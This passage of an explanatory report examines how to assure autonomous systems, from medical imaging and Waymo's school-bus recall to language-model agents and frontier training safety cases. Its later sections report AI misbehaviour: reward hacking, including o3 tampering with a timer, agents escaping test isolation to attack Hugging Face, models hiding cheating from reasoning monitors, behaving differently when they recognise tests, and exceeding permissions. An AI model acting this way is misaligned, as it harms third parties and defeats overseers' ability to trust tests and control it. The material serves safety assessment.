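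| Scans from approved scanners | Scanner model, settings, patient's age | A new disease, or a rare one missing from the data |
| Food-sorting machine | Lighting, background, size of the object | Foreign objects that resemble food |
| Aircraft on a known runway | Position, time of day, weather | A worn or hidden centreline, an obstacle |
| Shuttle on a city street | Position, time of day, weather | Almost anything that people can bring onto a road |

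In the hospital, a few lines of ordinary code can reject a scan from an unapproved machine, and staff can plan new tests before a new scanner arrives. The hospital also eventually learns the true diagnoses, so it can measure real errors and recalibrate. Monitoring for shift is therefore nearly solved there, except for new diseases. The food-sorting machine's operators control its camera just as strictly, but they don't control what falls past it, so the machine still depends on a detector that checks individual objects.

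On the street, conventional checks can keep the shuttle off unapproved roads and out of the snow, but they cannot cover everything that might appear in front of it. Recognising individual unfamiliar inputs there remains unsolved. The problem is specific to autonomy because a licensed driver can usually recognise that something in the road is strange and slow down.

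## Systems that learn in use or pursue open-ended goals

A hospital that finds a shift in its scans will usually want the maker to retrain the network, but the assessor has not examined the retrained network. Conventional approval applies to one fixed version of a system, because the tests, proofs and failure records all describe that version. Alexander and colleagues avoided this difficulty by giving their imaging device a fixed network.

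Three kinds of system do not fit this form of approval.

- A system with updates stays fixed between releases, but its maker keeps replacing it with new versions.
- A system that learns in use adjusts its own parameters as it works, so nobody has tested the exact version that is running.
- A goal-directed agent receives a goal and chooses its own steps towards it. Its software may never change, but the assessor can't tell in advance what it will do.

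### Updates described in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make the changes it describes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for such plans in December 2022. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and replaces a December 2024 version.

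Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of a plan. For the imaging device, they might look like this.

- **Planned changes.** The maker intends to retrain the network for a newer model of the same type of scanner. The plan also has to state whether the change is automatic and whether every hospital gets the same version.
- **Methods.** The maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the network, test it and release it. The new version has to detect at least 90% of ill patients on the new scanner and do no worse than the original on the old one. If it fails, the maker doesn't release it.
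- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. Retraining for the new scanner might, for example, make the device worse at reading children's scans.

The maker still has to submit a new application for any significant change the plan doesn't cover, such as diagnosing a second disease, and usually for changes to the plan itself.

The tests can require a lot of data. Measuring a detection rate of around 90% to within one percentage point requires about 3,500 ill patients. A hospital that makes 200 scans a day, with one ill patient in 100, would need almost five years to scan that many, so the maker has to combine records from many hospitals.

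Small losses can also add up over successive updates. If the plan lets each version detect up to one percentage point fewer ill patients than the one before, ten updates could reduce detection from 90% to 80% without any of them failing its test. Jean Feng and colleagues (2021) studied this gradual decline, which they call bio-creep, in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*. The maker of the imaging device can limit the decline by comparing every new version with the original.

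Such plans suit narrow changes with predictable effects. On a city street, an update can affect situations that its developers were not thinking about.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped for school buses and then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, traces the fault to a software release of 20 August.

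The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and moved off while its stop arm was still out. The feature had not caused this behaviour before, and developers who retested only the prediction software could easily have missed the problem.

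Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule. It validated the fix and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions when it filed the recall on 10 December.

On 20 November the city's school district, Austin ISD (2025), told Waymo that it had recorded 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, five of them after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo had said the updates were in place. In one, a student was still in the road. Some cars did not receive the updates until 17 November, so the five cases are weaker evidence against the updates than they seem.

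NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a clearer case. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus, then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November correction addressed what made the car itself move off, but here a person's mistake led to the same result. A simulation in which the assistant always answered correctly would not have revealed this problem. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the signals did not reliably stop human drivers either.

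NHTSA's investigation began in October 2025 after a Waymo car came out of a side street and turned left around the front of a stopped bus. In December, NHTSA (2025) asked Waymo about its tests, the role of its remote assistants and every relevant design change since March 2020. The FDA's procedure requires a manufacturer to describe its tests before releasing an update, whereas NHTSA asked for the evidence after the violations.

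On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). That period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation.

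How long a clean record has to be depends on the claim. Austin had been recording about 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, the chance of two weeks without a violation would be about 5%, so two clean weeks of term would be good evidence of some improvement. Showing with 95% confidence that violations are rarer than one per 36-week school year would take about three clean school years, and Waymo will have replaced the software many times by then.

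A school district official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning".

### Learning in use

A car that learned from its own mistakes would not have to wait for an update, but its test results would go out of date as it drove. Similarly, if the imaging device adjusted its network after every scan, the hospital's test of 3,000 scans would cover 3,000 slightly different networks, with one scan each.

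Many of these systems use reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually chooses the actions that lead to higher rewards more often. Alexander and colleagues take their list of what can go wrong from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016).

- **Unsafe exploration.** The system has to try unfamiliar actions to find out whether they are better. If the imaging device gave a random answer to one scan in 100 for this purpose, two patients a day would get a diagnosis chosen by chance.
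- **Side effects.** The system harms something that its reward leaves out. A shuttle that earns its reward for punctuality might learn to drive fast through puddles and soak people at the bus stop.
- **Reward hacking.** The system satisfies the measured objective by unwanted means. Suppose the imaging device loses points whenever a patient with an *All-Clear* later falls ill. It could avoid ever losing points by answering *Re-Image* to everybody.

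The list also includes systems that need an impractical amount of supervision. If a radiologist has to mark each of a device's answers right or wrong so that it can learn, the device saves the radiologist no work.

Reward hacking often surprises designers. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, repeatedly crashing and catching fire. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

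Systems that learn before release can develop the same unwanted behaviour, but their developers have a chance to find and correct it first. Alexander and colleagues therefore classed learning in use as a problem that is not demonstrably solvable. In 2018 they found few of the proposed remedies compelling and none ready for general engineering use.

There is a mathematical reason for pessimism about reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a measured objective unhackable if no change of behaviour can raise the measured score while lowering the true one. They proved that if a system can choose any behaviour, including random mixtures of actions, an objective is unhackable only when one of the two scores is the same whatever the system does. Such a score is useless for training. If the designers restrict the system to a finite list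 of behaviours, useful unhackable objectives exist, but the designers still have to find one.

### What safe-learning methods guarantee

Researchers have made more progress on unsafe exploration. One algorithm, SafeOpt, tries only settings that earlier measurements show to be safe. Yanan Sui and colleagues presented it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015).

Suppose a shuttle is learning how fast it can take a bend. Its sideways acceleration must stay below 2 m/s² so that standing passengers don't fall, and engineers know that this rises by at most 0.5 m/s² for each extra metre per second of speed. At 5 m/s the shuttle measures 0.63 m/s². It can therefore safely try

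5 + (2 − 0.63) ÷ 0.5 = 7.74 m/s

At that speed it measures 1.50 m/s², so it can next try 8.74 m/s, and then 8.92 m/s. The speed approaches the true limit of about 8.94 m/s without crossing it. The full algorithm also accounts for measurement errors, so its guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty.

The guarantee depends on a known safe speed to start from, a correct figure for how quickly the acceleration rises, and a bend that stays the same. If the tyres lose grip at 1 m/s² on an icy morning, the shuttle will slide above 6.3 m/s, so the speed it learned in summer is dangerous.

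Constrained policy optimisation, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, limits the average amount of harm while the system learns. Shielding, which Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described in 2018, blocks any action that could break a written rule, much as the monitor in a Simplex architecture does.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | Average harm stays close to a set limit | Accurate estimates of harm; small changes at each step |
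| SafeOpt | With high probability, no trial crosses the limit | A safe starting point; a known bound on how fast conditions worsen; an unchanging environment |
| Shielding | No action breaks the written rule | A rule that covers the danger; a correct model of what each action can lead to |

A limit on average harm, such as one crash per 1,000 trips, is weak protection because it still allows crashes. Stronger guarantees require more knowledge in advance. The survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke et al., 2022) describes a similar trade-off.

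None of the three methods protects against a side effect that nobody included in the limits, so they all depend on the hazard list. They also help very little with the imaging device, because it has no safe answer to start from and the harm from a false *All-Clear* may not appear for months.

Developers can avoid the problem by replacing learning in use with updates. The device records what happens, its maker retrains a copy of the network, and the copy replaces the original only after it passes the planned tests. The device adapts more slowly, but each version stays fixed long enough to test.

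### Agents built on language models

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and running it repeatedly until it finishes a task. A user might ask the agent to book a trip or fix a program without specifying the steps.

In a guideword study, a team works through a system's intended actions one by one. The shuttle has a manageable number of them, but an agent with a command line can run almost any program. Whether an action is dangerous can also depend on where it is taken. For example, an agent freeing up space on a hospital's server might delete old scans, which could be duplicates or the only record of a patient's illness.

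An operational design domain is equally hard to define for an agent. Engineers can describe the shuttle's domain by its roads, speeds and weather. An agent's domain includes anything a user might request, every file and web page it reads, and every other system it can reach. Somebody could also plant instructions on a web page to mislead the agent.

There are also too many possible behaviours for tests to cover. With only 20 possible actions at each step, a ten-step task allows about ten trillion sequences. Most of these are pointless, but testers have no agreed list of features, comparable to fog and glare, for choosing a representative sample.

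Agents also hack their rewards. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30% of attempts at one set of research tasks. When asked to make a program run faster, it sometimes tampered with the timer instead. On a broader set of tasks, METR found cheating in fewer than 1% of attempts.

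Designers can limit the harm an agent does by restricting what it can reach, just as a geofence restricts where a drone can fly. This makes the boundary around the agent critical to safety.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated while it evaluated their ability to attack computer systems. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

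METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

If METR is right about the motive, the incident resembles reward hacking, because the agents were pursuing the score by means that nobody wanted. It also shows that harm can occur before a system enters service. A manufacturer can usually test an elevator computer on a bench without endangering anyone, but here the test led to the attack. The 1,200 agents could also influence each other, so they did not provide 1,200 independent chances to behave well.

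OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that isolation alone cannot contain highly capable models. The company now keeps the computers that train its most advanced models off the live internet, monitors all internal use of models with tools, and has its strongest models try to break out of their restrictions. These trials can reveal weaknesses, but a failure to escape shows only that the current models did not find a way out, and a more capable model might find one.

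### Safety cases for training

Most safety cases support a decision to put a system into service. After the incident, OpenAI proposed using them earlier, during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

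The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main guidelines, which can be read as the outline of an argument.

| Claim | Evidence or safeguard |
|---|---|
| Training does not encourage misbehaviour | Checks of the training tasks for exploitable flaws; penalties for reward hacking |
| The model cannot get out | Repeated attempts to break the isolation, using versions of the model in training |
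| Staff will notice misbehaviour in time | Live monitoring; alerts that can pause a run automatically |
| Investigators can establish what happened | Records that neither staff nor agents can alter |

One guideline is that the automated graders that assign rewards should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If they did, training could teach the model to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised models for thinking about cheating, and some continued to cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning.

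*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. By November 2026, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer needs further arguments for deployment.

Outside commentators are cautious. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), writing in the University of York's established safety-case tradition, think the foundations of safety cases need rethinking for frontier AI (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*). One difficulty is that a safety case applies to a given context, but users of a general-purpose agent supply the context themselves. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure whether OpenAI's proposal would be enough but thought fully implementing it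 would be a great improvement.

In 2025 Anthropic, another AI developer, published a comparable document, a pilot report arguing that its models posed a very low risk of sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Independent reviewers at METR agreed with the overall conclusion, but not with all of the reasoning. Reviewers can therefore examine such arguments usefully, though they do not yet have an agreed standard for how much evidence is enough.

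### Systems that recognise tests

Much of the evidence in these cases comes from tests, which are informative only if the system behaves the same way in use. Conventional software can behave differently in tests if somebody programs it to. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had written software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A language model might behave differently in tests without being programmed to.

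Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task out of 100, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will misbehave in only one test out of 1,000. It would have a 74% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, compared with 5% for a model that misbehaves equally often in real tasks but cannot recognise tests.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models recognise tests, using 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models recognised tests more easily when the task involved using tools.

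There is evidence that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 not to take hidden actions against its instructions. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and hidden actions became more frequent when the researchers manipulated its reasoning to reduce this awareness. Part of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the model suspected it was being tested.

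By 2026 the problem was affecting assessments of new models. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests. But because the model frequently remarked that it was being tested, Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's real tendencies without substantial further work.

Test awareness weakens good results more than bad ones, because a model that does well may be behaving well only because it has recognised the test. Misbehaviour in a test is still a clear reason to withhold a model. OpenAI, for example, cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its permissions.

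OpenAI's guidelines suggest tracking how often models recognise tests and stopping a run when the rate is too high. A low measured rate is reassuring only if models reveal when they recognise a test. Developers can also make tests more realistic or monitor real use. Monitoring avoids the difference between tests and real use, but by then the system can already do harm.

### Which cases are specific to autonomy

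Updates cause problems in any large program. For conventional code, the accepted method is to trace which requirements and functions a change could affect, then repeat the relevant tests. Retraining can change every weight in a network at once, so engineers cannot trace its effects in a comparable way. Approving retrained components is therefore a problem specific to autonomy. It is the closest of the three to a solution, at least for medical devices with narrow, planned changes. The FDA's procedure determines when a maker may release an update, but the maker still needs convincing evidence that the new network is safe. The school-bus case suggests that a solution for driving on open streets is much further away. Part of that case is general, since a change in hand-written code could also interact badly with an old feature, and a remote assistant can give the wrong answer about a bus whatever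 software the car runs.

Assuring systems that learn in use is also a challenge specific to autonomy, because fixed code does not learn and society already has accepted ways for people to learn dangerous work, such as dual-control cars and supervised surgery. A solution is close only where engineers can measure the danger, start from a safe setting and bound how quickly the danger can increase. The 2018 assessment still holds elsewhere.

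The alternative to a goal-directed agent is an employee with the same task. Employees also cheat, and they also behave better when watched, but employers have references, professional licences, legal penalties and long experience of how people behave. Assessors have no equivalent for an agent that can act thousands of times faster and run in thousands of copies. This problem is specific to autonomy and is the furthest from a solution. It becomes easier as the agent's permissions shrink. If an agent can only read a clinic's appointment list and suggest changes for a clerk to confirm, engineers can list most of what it could do wrong and enforce the limits with conventional code.
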